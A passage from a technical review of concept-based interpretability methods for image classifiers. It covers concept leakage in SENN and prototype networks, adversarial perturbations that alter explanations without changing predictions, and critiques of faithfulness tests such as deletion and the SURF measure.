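| Concepts as vectors (CEM) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Concepts as probability distributions (ProbCBM) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based model (ECBM) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model looks almost perfect only because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, which keeps the concepts clean.

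SENN has a similar bypass. Its relevance network computes θ(x) from the whole image, so the relevance scores alone can identify the class. In the extreme case, every concept could equal 1 on every image and the relevance scores could still classify the images. The stability penalty would not prevent this, because with constant concepts it reduces to the size of the gradient of f, which is close to zero wherever the class scores are nearly flat. The reconstruction penalty would discourage constant concepts, but its weight is very small. SENN's accuracy is therefore not a good measure of how much information about the label its concepts preserve.

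Most leakage measures also need true concept labels, which SENN and prototype networks don't have. One could ask people to name a learned concept and mark which new images show it, then compare their labels with the network's values for that concept. But if the two didn't match, it would be hard to tell leakage from a badly chosen name.

### Changing the explanation without changing the prediction

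Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, found that small changes to an image can replace the concepts a model finds in it without changing the prediction. They attacked a SENN with 12 concepts and Li and colleagues' prototype network with 15 prototypes, both trained on handwritten digits.

For SENN, they took an image x, such as a nine, and a target image x_t of another digit, such as a two. They then searched for a changed image x* that minimises

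‖h(x*) − h(x_t)‖ + λL_y(f(x*), y),

where L_y is the classification error for the original digit. The first term pulls the concepts towards those of the two, and the second keeps the prediction at nine. No pixel could change by more than 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in this attack, that is a fairly large change, though the digit still looks like a nine.

Across the test images, the attack typically brought an image's concepts closer to those of a different digit than the concepts of two ordinary images of the same digit are to each other. This happened even though the comparison favoured the network, since Zheng and colleagues tried only 100 targets for the attack but searched all the test images for the closest ordinary pair.

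The researchers had expected the relevance scores to respond as if the image were a two, but the scores hardly changed. If the concepts resemble those of a two and the network still predicts nine, the relevance scores probably contain much of the information about the class. This would be expected if SENN uses the bypass described above.

SENN's stability measure can't detect such an attack, because a large change in the concepts with almost no change in the relevance scores counts as very stable.

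The prototype network uses the same weights for every image, so its stability score is perfect by definition, even when an attack changes the distances to the prototypes. In one example, an attack increased the distance between an image of a two and a prototype of a two from 0.23 to 1.29, and the nearest prototype became a zero at 0.94. The network still predicted "two", which is possible because it adds up all 15 weighted distances, so the nearest prototype is only part of the explanation. A reader who looked only at that prototype would think the network predicted "two" because the image resembled a zero.

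Zheng and colleagues suggest training the concept encoder on such attacks or limiting how quickly its output can change. Diversity doesn't provide either protection, since two concepts can be orthogonal and both easy to manipulate. Sinha and Zhang describe later attacks on concept bottleneck models that erase a concept, introduce one, or do both without changing the prediction, so labelling the concepts doesn't remove the problem.

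### Testing faithfulness

The usual test of faithfulness deletes the concepts that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that such tests are unreliable because it is unclear how to delete a concept without affecting others. Deletion may also create an internal vector that no real image produces, and a network can behave unpredictably on such a vector.

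Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider deleting a concept more reliable in SENN, where it removes exactly one term from the sum, but the result can still be hard to interpret. If a "redness" concept lies between 4 and 6 in every photograph, deleting it corresponds to a redness of zero, which no bird in the collection has. Overlap between concepts adds to the difficulty, since deleting "large talons" while keeping "hooked beak" tests a combination that hardly occurs in nature. Deletion tests could therefore be easier to interpret if the concepts were more independent.

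Kumar and Ahuja instead compute the network's output from the explanation alone and compare it with the real output. They work with methods that explain networks after training. These methods represent each concept as a direction in the network's internal space and give it an importance score. Their measure, SURF, adds up the concept values weighted by importance, as a reader would, and counts errors on all classes instead of only the predicted one.

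Gradually replacing the concepts with random ones should make an explanation less faithful, so a sound measure should give it a lower score. Of the measures compared, only SURF passed this test. Earlier measures first rebuild the network's internal vector from the concepts, sometimes with an extra trained network, and then run the rest of the original model on it. Enough random directions can preserve the whole vector, so these measures may give meaningless concepts a good score. By SURF's standard, many visually appealing explanations were unfaithful.

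Bhusal and colleagues' method also does well on faithfulness, but they used deletion tests of the kind that Kumar and Ahuja reject. In Bhusal and colleagues' example of recognising a rabbit, CRAFT ranks "head" as the most important concept, whereas their method ranks the fur on the body first. Many people would find CRAFT's explanation more natural, but it may still be wrong, since its appeal to people isn't evidence about what the network uses.

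Kumar and Ahuja exempt self-explaining networks from such checks because the explanation and the model are the same, but this is true only of the arithmetic. Their check with random concepts would also be useful for diversity measures, because random directions are nearly orthogonal and a set of meaningless concepts would therefore score very well on any measure based on angles.
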